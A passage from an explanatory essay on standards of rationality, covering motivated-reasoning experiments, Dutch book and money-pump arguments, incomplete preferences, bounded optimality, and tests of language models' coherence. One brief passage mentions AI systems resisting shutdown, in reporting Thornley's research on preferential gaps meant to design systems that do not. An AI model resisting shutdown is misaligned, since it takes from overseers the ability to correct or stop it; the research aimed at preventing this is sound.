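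The task with the red and blue dots was different because people had up to 40 seconds and could count. Those who said they always counted were right 88% of the time and showed hardly any wishful thinking. Among those who counted only sometimes, the larger bonus reduced wishful thinking. People chose whether to count, so those who counted may have differed from the others in other ways, but the results suggest that rewards reduce wishful thinking when they lead people to get better evidence.

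Paying for accuracy is therefore a poor way to tell the two explanations apart. The Nairobi students' errors survived a hundredfold increase in stakes with no apparent motive, so persistence at high stakes is not good evidence of deep-seated motivated reasoning, though researchers sometimes treat it as such. The occasional counters' wishful thinking shrank with higher pay, so a bias that shrinks this way isn't necessarily due to laziness.

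### What each design holds fixed

| Study | What stays the same | What varies | Sign of a motive | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thaler | How informative the message is, given the person's own guess | Whether it suits their party | Yes, 9 points | Guesses may not be true medians |
| Little and Nunnari, endorsements | The facts people end up with | Whether the endorsements come first | No | Weak reasons and neutral proposals |
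| Little and Nunnari, arguing | The mix of facts and the task of arguing | Whether people know their side while reading | Yes, 4.7 points | People may read for useful material, without any wish |
| Gelpí and colleagues, second study | The structure of the problem and the test results | Whether one answer would raise taxes | No | The tax was imaginary |
| Engelmann and colleagues, first four experiments | The patterns and the pay for accuracy | Which pattern threatens harm | Yes, 4 to 17 points | Unsure people may just pick the nicer answer |
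| Stagnaro and colleagues | The arithmetic | Whether the correct answer suits the person's politics | Yes, but no stronger in numerate people | Measures of prior belief are rough |
| Enke and colleagues | The problems, none with a welcome answer | The size of the bonus | Not tested | People may not know they are wrong |

The experiments disagree most clearly about party loyalty, which affected how much people trusted the sources in Thaler's experiment but not how they read reasons about ballot proposals. This may be because crime and climate change are already partisan topics, while ranked-choice voting mostly is not.

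The results agree better on when motives matter. When wishes clearly changed people's answers, the shift was modest, and people still used the evidence. In the perceptual tasks, where the researchers varied the difficulty directly, the shift was largest when the evidence was hardest to read, and it nearly vanished among people who counted every dot. Wishes therefore seem to affect answers only when people are uncertain, and limited processing is one source of that uncertainty. If so, hope and limited thinking may be two parts of the same process behind a founder's 80%.

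## Which standard a rational agent should meet

Calling the founder's 80% a mistake requires a standard, whether it comes from hope, limited thinking or both. So far the standard has mostly been Bayesian updating on the available evidence, but there are others, and researchers who disagree about whether people are rational are sometimes just using different ones. *Rethinking Rationality* (Pothos and Pleskac, 2022) divides theories of rationality into those concerned with consistency and those concerned with how well an agent achieves its goals. The four standards below include both kinds.

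### Four standards

An agent is coherent if its degrees of belief obey the axioms of probability and its preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory. There are four axioms for preferences:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
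- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it prefers a 10% chance of A to a 10% chance of B when the other 90% is the same, and likewise for any other chance.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then it prefers some gamble between A and C to B, and prefers B to some other such gamble.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that agents rank their options as if by expected utility if and only if they satisfy all four axioms. None of the axioms concerns the outside world, so a coherent agent can be wrong about almost everything.

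Accuracy is how close an agent's confidence comes to the truth. A common measure, the Brier score, counts a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, and squares the difference between that number and the agent's confidence. Lower scores are better. If the company fails, the founder's 80% forecast scores 0.64, while a forecast of 20% would have scored 0.04. If 20% of a large group of companies succeed, forecasts of 80% for each company average 0.52 and forecasts of 20% average 0.16. Accuracy differs from epistemic rationality because someone can respond perfectly to the evidence and still be wrong.

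Ecological rationality, which the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has done much to promote, is success in the agent's own environment. It can be measured for a given way of deciding by adding up how well the agent does in each situation where it uses that method, weighted by how often the situation arises, so consistency matters only if it raises the total.

One of Gigerenzer's examples is a rule called take-the-best. To guess which of two cities is larger, a person using the rule starts with the most reliable clue, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league. If only one city has such a team, they choose that city. Otherwise they go on to the next clue. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared this rule with multiple regression, which weighs all the clues together, on 20 real prediction problems. On new cases, take-the-best was right 71% of the time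 and regression 68%. A method that uses more information can do worse because it also fits chance patterns in the data it learned from.

The most exact account of the best use of limited resources comes from computer science. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian defined a bounded-optimal agent as one that runs the program l*, where:

l* = argmax over l in L_M of V(l, M, E)

M is the machine, L_M is the set of programs it can run, E is the environment, and V is the expected value of the outcome when M runs program l in E. The resource-rational objective subtracts a penalty for thinking as a separate term. Here, V already includes any loss caused by a slow program acting late.

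As with resource rationality, a single mistake does not prove that an agent falls short of bounded optimality. A bounded-optimal chess program will sometimes make a losing move that a slower program would have avoided.

### The argument from sure loss

Suppose an agent is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 50% confident that it will not. As in the earlier example of incoherent betting, a bookmaker can sell it a bet on each outcome, for $60 and $50, when only one of the two will pay out $100. It loses $10 whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Alan Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, sets out the case that this agent is irrational roughly as follows:

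1. Your degrees of belief match the prices at which you would buy or sell bets.
2. If your prices break the axioms of probability, there is a set of bets at those prices that loses money whatever happens.
3. If there is such a set of bets, you are open to a sure loss.
4. If you are open to a sure loss, you are irrational.

Step 2 is a theorem, but on its own it gives no reason to obey the axioms, because people who obey them might also be exposed to a guaranteed loss. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman ruled this out in 1955, when they independently proved that no set of bets at coherent prices guarantees a loss.

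The other steps are less secure. Step 1 treats the price a person pays for a bet as a measure of their confidence, but someone who needs one more dollar for the bus home may sensibly accept terrible odds for a chance of getting it. Step 3 assumes that two bets together are worth the sum of their separate values. Hájek imagines being confident that Labour will win an election and that his wife is in a good mood. She hates him betting on politics, so betting on Labour makes a bet on her good mood worth less.

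Step 4 attracts the most objections. An agent can refuse to bet, or may never meet a bookmaker who would exploit it. By analogy, Hájek points out that going to Venice makes it possible to die there, which is hardly a reason to stay away.

The agent's prices also make a sure gain possible. If it thinks $60 and $50 are fair, it should be as willing to sell the two bets as to buy them, and selling both brings in $110 against a certain payout of $100. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes Hájek's answer, which is to assume that agents accept any bet they consider fair or better than fair. A coherent agent who puts rain at 55% and dry weather at 45% would then sell both bets too, since each price is higher than it thinks the bet is worth. Coherent agents can therefore make the sure gains without accepting the sure losses that only incoherent agents accept.

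Some sure losses involve no fault. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to an unproved mathematical claim that is in fact a theorem. If they sell a bet for $50 that pays $100 if the claim is true, they are certain to lose, but 50% may have been the right confidence given what they knew. Hájek accepts that the Dutch book argument concerns an ideal for agents who know every truth of logic, not for humans.

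Frank Ramsey, who introduced the argument in 1926, also suggested a reading on which the agent in the rain example is irrational, not just at risk of losing money. The two bets together amount to $100 in cash. The agent values them at $110 when it considers them one at a time and at $100 when it sees what they add up to, so it has given one thing two values. The philosophers Brian Skyrms and Brad Armendt defend this reading, on which the loss only illustrates an inconsistency that would exist without any bets.

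On this view, the fault still lies in how the agent values bets. David Christensen's *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (1996) instead compares it to a fault in logic. Someone who is more confident that it will rain than that it will rain or snow has made a mistake about the weather, even if they don't care about money.

Another argument for coherent beliefs appeals to accuracy rather than bets. An agent that assigns 60% to "rain" and 50% to "no rain" has a total squared error of 0.41 if it rains and 0.61 if it stays dry. An agent that assigns 55% and 45% has errors of 0.405 and 0.605, so it is closer to the truth in either case. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce proved that, if the measure of accuracy meets certain conditions, every incoherent set of beliefs has a coherent rival that is more accurate whatever happens.

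Those conditions matter because if error is the plain distance from the truth, not its square, the two agents tie at 0.9 in the rain and 1.1 in dry weather. But plain distance is a poor measure, because someone who thinks rain is 60% likely would expect to score best by claiming to be certain of rain.

The $10 loss is therefore only a risk, and usually a remote one. The inconsistency is a fault whether or not anyone exploits it, but here it adds only 0.005 to the agent's error. The founder's belief is perfectly coherent, yet it adds an average of 0.72 by the same two-sided measure.

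### Whether preferences must be complete

Some writers on AI safety have argued more broadly that an agent who does not maximize expected utility will sometimes give up things it values for nothing, that sufficiently advanced AI systems will not do this, and that they will therefore maximize expected utility. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023) replies that no theorem supports the first claim. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem identifies the preferences that expected utility can represent, and does not concern losses. The Dutch book theorems are about losses, but they constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem rules out policies that are worse than some alternative, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

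Completeness is the axiom most in doubt. Suppose a founder has no preference between running the company and moving home to care for a sick father. If this is indifference, adding $1,000 to either option should make the founder prefer it. If the founder still has no preference, there is what philosophers call a preferential gap, and the founder's preferences are incomplete. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) names Robert Aumann and Truman Bewley among the theorists who deny that rationality forbids such gaps.

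A gap seems to leave the founder open to exploitation. A trader who can arrange either life could offer to swap the company for the life at home, and then to swap the life at home for the company minus $1,000. The founder has no preference against either swap, so they might accept both and end up with the company they started with, but $1,000 poorer. An argument that an agent could pay in this way for something it could have kept for free is called a money-pump argument.

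The founder does not have to accept, however. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. Under this policy, a founder who has given up the company would refuse to take it back at a loss. Refusing does not go against the founder's preferences, because the founder does not prefer the company minus $1,000 to the life at home.

A cruder policy is to swap only for something you strictly prefer. It stops this money pump but can miss a gain, as Thornley explains in a comment on the post *Why Not Subagents*. If the trader's second offer were the company plus $1,000, a founder with the cruder policy would refuse the first swap and so never get the extra $1,000.

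In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson defends completeness with a longer series of offers that the founder knows about in advance. Accepting any offer ends the series.

| Offer | If the founder accepts | If the founder refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Company, minus $1,000 | Offer 2 |
| 2 | Company, minus $2,000 | Offer 3 |
| 3 | Home, with nothing lost | Offer 4 |
| 4 | Home, minus $1,000 | Company, with nothing lost |

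A careful founder reasons backwards from the last offer. At offer 4 they have no preference, so they might choose either option. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave them at home minus $1,000, and could not lead to anything they prefer to being at home with nothing lost, so they would accept offer 3. Offer 2 is then a choice between the company minus $2,000 and home, and again they might choose either. Refusing offer 1 could therefore leave them with the company minus $2,000, and could not lead to anything they prefer to the company minus $1,000. So the founder accepts offer 1 and pays $1,000, although refusing every offer would have kept the company for free.

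A founder who follows Thornley's policy loses nothing. Having turned down the chance to go home without a loss, they would not accept going home with a $1,000 loss, and having refused to lose $1,000, they would not agree to lose $2,000. Gustafsson had already considered a similar policy. He accepts that it would block the argument if rationality required people to follow it, but denies that it does. By offer 4, the founder can no longer go home without a loss. Gustafsson thinks only the remaining options should guide the choice, so he sees nothing irrational in going home with a $1,000 loss.

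He may be right that abandoning the policy is not irrational, but neither is following it, and a founder who follows it is safe. Gustafsson argues that the founder should take precautions even when certain of what they would choose later, because whether a choice is rational now cannot depend on which choice they will make. This is hard to accept, because it means that a founder who knows they would refuse to lose $2,000 should still pay $1,000 to avoid losing it.

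The two also partly answer different questions. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, so it does not matter to him whether a trader ever turns up, since being rational should not depend on luck. The argument about AI is a prediction of what advanced systems will do. To rebut that prediction, it is enough to show that a system could have incomplete preferences and a sensible policy for avoiding losses.

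A commenter on Sami Petersen's post *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* suspects that such a system would pick a plan at the start and then act like an ordinary maximizer with complete preferences. Petersen disagrees. Offered the company, the company plus $1,000, or home, an agent with a preferential gap might choose home today and the company plus $1,000 tomorrow. A strict preference for home cannot explain both choices, and Petersen argues that indifference cannot explain the agent's whole pattern of choices either. The dispute matters to Thornley, who hopes to use preferential gaps to design AI systems that do not resist being shut down.

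Gaps cause more trouble when chance is involved. Consider three gambles on one coin toss:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| X | Company plus $1 | Home plus $1 |
| Y | Company | Home |
| Z | Home | Company |

X is better than Y however the coin lands. Y and Z give the same chances of the same things, so they seem equally good, which should make X better than Z. But a founder with a gap has no preference between the results of X and Z on either heads or tails, so Z never does worse than X. By one principle, you should not prefer an option to one that never does worse. According to *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, any plausible decision theory for incomplete preferences that obeys this principle will violate transitivity. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves a similar conflict with the independence axiom. These puzzles are a better reason to want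 complete preferences than the threat of a trader, though someone might reasonably give up one of the other principles instead.

### What limited agents ought to do

An agent might accept a standard and be unable to meet it. The case for a resource-bounded standard starts from this problem:

1. If an agent ought to do something, it can do it.
2. No limited agent can update exactly on every problem it meets, or know every truth of logic.
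3. So it is not the case that limited agents ought to do these things.
4. A limited agent still ought to think as well as it can, with the cost of thinking counted.
5. So the standard it ought to meet is the best use of its limited resources.

Completeness may be less demanding than it looks. Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options if you compared them. On this view, a person can have complete preferences without storing a ranking for every pair of options, just as a calculator can add numbers without storing the answer to every sum.

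Coherent beliefs can also require surprisingly little computation. A founder who faces 40 yes-or-no questions could pick one complete set of answers and be certain of it. To judge any combination of claims, however complicated, the founder would only have to check whether it was true under those answers. The resulting beliefs would obey every axiom of probability, but they would be absurd. The calculation becomes impossibly long only when the founder wants beliefs that are both coherent and fit the evidence.

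Critics object to the move from step 3 to step 5. They argue that being unable to do better excuses someone for falling short of a standard but doesn't change the standard. A student who has one hour for a three-hour exam may do as well as anyone could in that time and still get most of the answers wrong.

A defender of the bounded standard can agree, because the exact answer determines whether a belief is correct, while the bounded standard concerns which way of thinking to use. Advice to calculate the exact answer is useless to a founder whose calculation would take 35,000 years. The argument here depends on Step 4 rather than on "ought implies can", which only removes an obligation without replacing it.

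An agent may be unable to meet even the bounded standard, which is meant to allow for its limits. Some program always meets the standard, but the machine may have no way to find it. Likewise, the best way of thinking that a human brain could support may be one nobody has discovered, so a person could not decide to use it. This is less of a problem for an engineer, who chooses the machine's program. Bounded optimality is therefore more suitable as a goal for people who design programs or teach methods of thinking than as a basis for blaming the people who use them.

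Another objection is that the standard rules nothing out, since a theorist who can choose the cost freely can defend almost any behaviour as optimal. For example, in the earlier model of anchoring, each step of adjustment removes a fifth of the remaining error. Stopping after 4 steps is optimal if the cost per step is between 3.3 and 4.1 units, stopping after 10 is optimal if it is about 1, and not adjusting at all is optimal if it is 8 or more.

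The usual reply is to set the penalty for computation before looking at the behaviour. Experimenters can impose it, as Lieder and colleagues did by deducting 30 points per second, or estimate it in one task and apply it to another. For a computer, engineers can count the operations. The theory then makes predictions that can turn out false. If a person who stops after 4 steps is behaving optimally, quadrupling the penalty for errors should lead them to take 10 or 11. Multiplying it by a hundred should reduce the remaining bias from about 16 units to about 0.2. Raising the bonus a hundredfold for the students in Nairobi barely changed their anchoring, so their anchoring was not optimal under this version of the model. A defender could propose another version but would need independent evidence for it.

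Coherence faces a similar objection. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A seems incoherent, unless "A when I could have had B" is a different option from "A when I could have had C". If a theorist may describe options as finely as they like, any series of choices counts as coherent. Gustafsson prevents this by treating two outcomes as the same when rationality requires indifference between them, which means deciding what people may reasonably care about. Neither standard rules out much without such a judgement or a measurement.

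### Gigerenzer and the heuristics-and-biases school

Disagreement about standards is one reason for the long dispute between Gigerenzer and the researchers who followed Kahneman and Tversky. Its best-known example is the Linda problem, which describes a woman in a way that suggests she is a feminist and not a bank teller. In one version that Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1983, 85% of participants judged it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. That judgment cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

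Gigerenzer and his colleagues made several distinct objections. People may not take "probable" in its mathematical sense. They may do better when asked how many people out of 100 fit each description. On some views, probability applies only to repeated events, so there is no correct probability for a single person like Linda. Consistency may also be the wrong standard.

| Question | Kind | Where it stands |
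|---|---|---|
| Do most people make the Linda error in the original wording? | Fact | Yes |
| Does asking about numbers of people reduce such errors? | Fact | Yes, but many people still make them |
| Do people take "probable" in its mathematical sense? | Fact | Probably not always |
| Does inconsistency cost people anything? | Fact | Little evidence |
| Does probability apply to single cases? | Norm | Bayesians think so, strict frequentists do not |
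| Is harmless inconsistency a fault? | Norm | It depends on the standard |

The two sides disagreed less about the effect of asking for numbers of people than their tone suggested. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves reported in 1983 that the rate of a similar error, in a question about heart attacks, fell from 65% to 25% when they asked for a number of people out of 100 instead of a percentage. In Nairobi, counts and a diagram more than doubled the share of correct answers to the problems about rare diseases and events, but most answers were still wrong.

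The claim that probability does not apply to single cases is a weak defence of the Linda answers. On any view of probability, it is a mistake to prefer a bet on "feminist bank teller" to a bet on "bank teller" at the same price, because the first bet can never win when the second loses.

A better question is whether consistency matters. Pothos and Pleskac, citing a 2016 paper by Hal Arkes, Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig, say there is little evidence that people's actual inconsistencies harm them. Gustafsson mentions a related finding, that people do not let anyone pump money out of them continually, but he draws the opposite lesson. In his view, people who change their preferences to escape a pump have accepted that the old preferences were faulty.

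The shortage of evidence about harm also applies only to inconsistency. A doctor who ignores how rare a disease is may frighten hundreds of healthy patients, and that harm comes from the inaccurate judgment, whether or not it conflicts with the doctor's other beliefs.

An experiment can show that an effect exists, but whether the effect is irrational sometimes depends on which norm is correct. People rate a gamble more highly when they hear its chance of winning than when they hear its chance of losing, although the two descriptions are equivalent. This is usually considered a clear error, but *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects* (2022) argues that the rule against it presupposes complete preferences. If the founder has no settled preference between the company and home, hearing one of them described as "not abandoning my father" might reasonably decide the choice.

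### Three founders

Imagine three founders who each estimate their chance of success at 80%, when a complete record of similar companies would support 20%. As before, success is worth 100 and the job each founder gives up is worth 40.

The numerologist believes that the letters in a company's name decide its fate. This founder's beliefs all fit together, and whenever a well-named company fails, the founder explains that a competitor had a stronger name. The analyst consulted a respected database and weighed its figures correctly, but a software fault had deleted most of the records of failed companies. The optimist believes in success because the belief is comforting. As in the earlier case of a useful illusion, this founder cannot go back to the job, and the belief raises the true chance of success to 30%.

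| Standard | Numerologist | Analyst | Optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Pass | Pass | Pass, if the founder would also bet at 80% |
| Accuracy | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Success in the environment | Fail: gives up 40 for an expected 20 | Fails this time, but passes if such databases are usually sound | Pass: expects 30 instead of 20 |
| Best use of limited resources | Fail: checking the record would have been cheap | Pass, if more checking usually costs more than it gains | Pass, if no available way of thinking gives the same benefits without the error |

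Most people would call the numerologist irrational and the analyst unlucky, but coherence and accuracy don't distinguish them, because both founders are coherent and equally far from the truth. They differ in how well their beliefs fit the evidence they had, and epistemic rationality requires that fit. Calling the numerologist irrational on these grounds still requires some limit on priors, because a strict subjective Bayesian has to accept that a numerologist who started out sure enough of the theory has broken no rule.

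The two standards based on results are also awkward, because someone could meet them while holding an absurd belief. Suppose the numerologist keeps the job and only talks about company names at parties. The theory is as absurd as before, but it no longer does any harm, and correcting it might not be worth an hour's reading. This person could now meet both standards, unless having true beliefs is one of the numerologist's goals.

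The standards conflict most over the optimist, because the 80% is a poor estimate of the company's prospects but believing it makes the founder's life better. More evidence about the company would not resolve this conflict. An investor deciding whether to fund the company needs the accurate figure. A friend deciding whether to correct the founder also has to consider how the correction would affect the founder.

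## Testing AI systems for coherence and accuracy

In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), the economist Isaiah Andrews proposes testing language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by checking whether each model's answers to a batch of problems are consistent with one another. This takes no answer key or human graders. Similarly, anyone can check today whether a forecast of tomorrow's rain is consistent with the same forecaster's other forecasts, even though nobody can tell how accurate it is until tomorrow.

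The proposal relies on representation theorems, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's. These theorems state conditions that a set of answers meets if and only if some set of probabilities or some utility function accounts for all of them. If a model's answers pass a complete check of those conditions, no further test of the same answers could show that they are incoherent.

### The guaranteed loss

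For probabilities, Andrews starts from the mathematician Bruno de Finetti's version of the Dutch book theorem, and scores a model by the largest profit a bookmaker could guarantee, divided by the total size of the bets, where the size of a bet is the amount it pays out. In the earlier rain example, the agent gave rain 60% and dry weather 50%, and lost $10 on two $100 bets. Its score is 10 / 200 = 0.05. A coherent agent scores 0. In symbols:

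L(p) = max over b of [ min over ω of Σ bᵢ × (1ᵢ(ω) − pᵢ) ], with Σ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, and bᵢ is the size of the bookmaker's bet on it, which is negative when the bookmaker sells the bet. Each ω is a possible outcome, and 1ᵢ(ω) is 1 if event i happens in ω and 0 otherwise. The bookmaker chooses the bets that maximise the worst-case profit. In the rain example, the best choice is to sell half a unit of each bet. The profit is −0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05 if it rains, and 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05 if it stays dry.

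The score also measures how far the answers are from coherence, since it equals the smallest amount by which one could adjust every probability, up or down, to make them coherent. In the rain example, moving each answer by 5 points gives 55% and 45%.

A check of all the answers together can catch errors that smaller checks miss. Suppose that a model gives these invented forecasts:

| Event | Model's answer | Nearest coherent answer |
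|---|---|---|
| Rain in Boston | 40% | 42.5% |
| Rain in New York | 30% | 32.5% |
| Rain in both | 20% | 17.5% |
| Rain in at least one | 60% | 57.5% |

Any three of the model's answers are coherent, but the four together are not. The first two must add up to the same total as the last two, but the totals are 70% and 80%. The guaranteed loss is 0.025 per unit.

A computer can quickly find the best set of bets if the list of possible outcomes is short. But 20 unrelated yes-or-no events have over a million possible outcomes, so testers have to work with small batches of related events.

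Andrews reviews several studies that tested some aspects of coherence. In 2025 Paleka and colleagues found substantial violations of coherence in forecasts, even from models that write out intermediate reasoning steps before answering. In 2026 Kim and colleagues found that models' predictions violated a version of the martingale property, and reduced the violations with further training.

### Two purchases that contradict each other

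For choices, Andrews uses a test that economists developed for shoppers. The tester gives the model a budget and a list of prices, asks what it would buy, then changes the prices and asks again. Here are two invented purchases, each with a budget of $12:

| | Coffee | Tea | Model buys | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 coffees, 5 teas | $9 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 5 coffees, 2 teas | $9 |

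Each week, the model could have bought the other week's basket and had $3 left over. Its choice in week 1 therefore reveals a preference for the first basket, and its choice in week 2 reveals a preference for the second. No utility function on which more is better can explain both purchases.

These purchases violate the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). If a buyer's choices reveal, directly or through a chain of comparisons, that the buyer considers basket X at least as good as basket Y, then choosing Y when X would have cost less violates GARP. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that a set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function on which more is better accounts for all of them.

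Afriat also devised the critical cost efficiency index, which measures how badly a buyer breaks the rule. It treats a basket as a rejected alternative only if the basket cost no more than a fraction *e* of what the buyer spent. The index is the highest value of *e* at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, each rejected basket cost $9 when the buyer spent $12, so the index is 0.75. A common interpretation is that the buyer wasted up to a quarter of the budget, although Andrews notes that economists dispute this.

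The index can also miss a violation. Suppose that in week 2 the model instead has $15 and buys 6 coffees and 3 teas. This basket would have cost exactly $12 in week 1, so the first purchase reveals that the week 1 basket is at least as good. In week 2 the model rejects the week 1 basket, although it costs only $9. The purchases break GARP, but any *e* below 1 removes the tie in week 1, so the index is a perfect 1. Andrews proves that such ties practically never occur if the tester draws prices at random and the model spends its whole budget.

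The best-known result is for GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model that is now outdated. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the model and 347 Americans budget problems about risk, waiting for money, sharing with others, and food. The model's average consistency index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people's. But each problem offered only two goods, and the model faced a fairly small number of budgets, so there were few chances for its choices to contradict each other.

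Giving a test to a buyer who chooses at random can show whether the test is too easy. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes a check in which 100 simulated buyers each made 25 random allocations. Two of the study's four language models had indexes in the human range, and the other two had higher ones.

A random buyer is a weak benchmark, though. A model that always spends half its budget on each of two goods would score a perfect 1 at any prices, because that split maximizes a standard utility function. A high index may therefore reflect a simple rule.

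### Beliefs and preferences together

A model could state coherent probabilities and make consistent purchases, yet choose as if its beliefs changed from one decision to the next. Andrews therefore suggests a joint test, which the economists Echenique and Saito published in 2015. The model divides a budget between claims that each pay $1 if a particular event occurs, at prices that vary from round to round. It passes if a single set of probabilities and a single utility function can account for its choices in every round. The test assumes that the value of an extra dollar never rises as the model gets more money.

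Suppose that claims on rain and on dry weather each cost $1, and a model with $12 buys 8 claims on rain and 4 on dry weather. Buying more of one claim at equal prices makes sense only if rain is at least as likely as dry weather. The price of a claim on dry weather then rises to $2, and the model, again with $12, buys 2 claims on rain and 5 on dry weather. This makes sense only if dry weather is at least twice as likely as rain. No probability of rain is consistent with both purchases. Yet the purchases satisfy GARP, because the first set of claims would have cost $16 in the second round, more than the model had.

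In August 2026 Andrews knew of nobody who had run this test on a language model. The closest evidence comes from medicine. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues described patients to GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4. In one conversation they asked for the probability that the patient had a condition, and in another they asked the model to decide whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

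If a model's stated probability reflects everything the model has inferred about a patient, also knowing its decision should not improve predictions of whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses only 20 of them, and those 20 turn out to be ill more often than the rest. The decisions then contain information that the stated probability left out. Yamin and colleagues found such information in all 16 combinations of model and medical condition, though the amount was usually small for the stronger models. Knowing the decision reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with a lot of reasoning, and by about 15% for Llama 4.

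These figures may make the gap between beliefs and decisions look larger than it is. If a model's stated probability varies a little each time someone asks, a decision from a separate conversation works like a second reading of the same evidence, so including it would improve the prediction even if the model left nothing out on purpose.

Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the models' stated probabilities, like Dr. Baker's, had the martingale property when the model might learn one more fact about the patient. The estimates often violated it by a wide margin. Models whose decisions matched their probabilities well did not reliably do well on this test.

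### Newer tests of preferences

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested several families of models on the four expected-utility axioms. It found many violations, but consistently fewer in models that reasoned before answering.

Their other results suggest a reason. When nobody told the reasoning models what to aim for, they tended to choose the option that paid the most on average. Offered a sure $5 or a 10% chance of $100, such a model calculates that the gamble is worth $10 on average and takes it. An agent that always follows this calculation satisfies all four axioms. Reasoning may therefore have helped by getting the arithmetic right, which is little evidence of how the models handle choices that arithmetic can't settle, such as one between religious freedom and public health.

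In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) studied choices of that kind. Mazeika and colleagues had earlier reported that language models have coherent preferences, and that larger models are more coherent. Ajayi and colleagues reasoned that a model that prefers A to B should still prefer A after someone improves it. They wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement from worst to best. An invented example runs from a village that gets clean water one day a week to one that gets it every day. They compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each.

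When the models compared two versions from the same ladder, they picked the better one 97% of the time. They did much less well when comparing these versions with other statements. As a statement improved through its seven versions, a coherent model should have chosen it at least as often at every step, but this happened in 59.5% of cases on average.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
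|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 80% |
| GLM-4.5 | 80% | 71% |

Reasoning helped all the GPT-5.4 models, but larger size did not, and GLM-4.5 did worse with reasoning. The measure is strict, because one small dip in six steps counts as a failure. If dips were independent, an 8% chance of one at each step would be enough to produce the average score. But the measure would also give 100% to a model that always rejected the statement, however good the statement became, because that model would never show a dip. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its choices also changed unusually little from the worst version of the statement to the best.

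A model can make coherent choices and still be swayed by details that should not matter. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that the models it tested nearly always preferred more to less and had highly transitive preferences, but economically irrelevant features of a question could change their choices. Andrews suggests giving a model each problem in several wordings and counting any contradiction between its answers as a violation.

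### Whose coherence is it?

All these tests assume that the answers come from one agent. A language model can answer as a cautious pension adviser in one conversation and as a venture investor in the next, and it is not obvious that the two should agree. Suppose the model in the shopping example bought for a tea lover in week 1 and for a coffee lover in week 2. Each purchase then makes sense, and the index is 0.75 only because the test combines them.

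Andrews proposes assigning one role for each batch of questions and testing for coherence only within that role. This is sensible, but the tester has to fix the roles beforehand. Otherwise, the tester could excuse any contradiction by assigning the conflicting answers to different roles, just as a theorist can make any choices coherent by describing the options finely enough.

Coherence across roles sometimes matters too. If the adviser and the investor trade with the same company's money, one may sell an asset that the other then buys back at a higher price, and the company loses the difference. Their disagreement causes no such loss when they trade for different clients.

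The evidence on how roles affect coherence is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's index barely changed when they assigned it different demographic characteristics, but Andrews cites a 2025 paper by Wen in which specialist roles such as "biotechnology expert" or "economist" substantially reduced compliance with GARP. Differences in taste between roles cannot explain why choices within a role became less consistent. Perhaps a specialist role leads the model to weigh considerations from the specialty that are irrelevant to the purchase, but nobody has shown this.

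Tak and colleagues gave emotional roles to Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. Stronger emotions modestly reduced its compliance with the axioms but had a far larger effect on its choices. Without a role, the model switched from the sure payment to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble became worth more on average. In a fearful role, it hardly ever gambled, whatever the odds. Someone who always refuses to gamble can be perfectly coherent, so a coherence score would hardly reflect this change.

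### Coherent and wrong

Andrews stresses that a model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and goals. The numerologist founder's beliefs, for example, would have a guaranteed loss of zero.

This matters more if developers use the scores in training, as Andrews also proposes. A model could reduce its guaranteed loss to zero by learning to make its forecasts consistent with each other, but also by treating all outcomes as equally likely, whatever the evidence. Andrews therefore wants to add the coherence penalty to other training signals.

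Paleka and colleagues found that models with more consistent forecasts also made more accurate ones. But capable models may simply be better at both, so training a model for consistency might not make it more accurate. Andrews cites more encouraging evidence from Chandak and colleagues, who trained a model on the outcomes of real forecasts and found that its consistency also improved, although they had not trained it for that.

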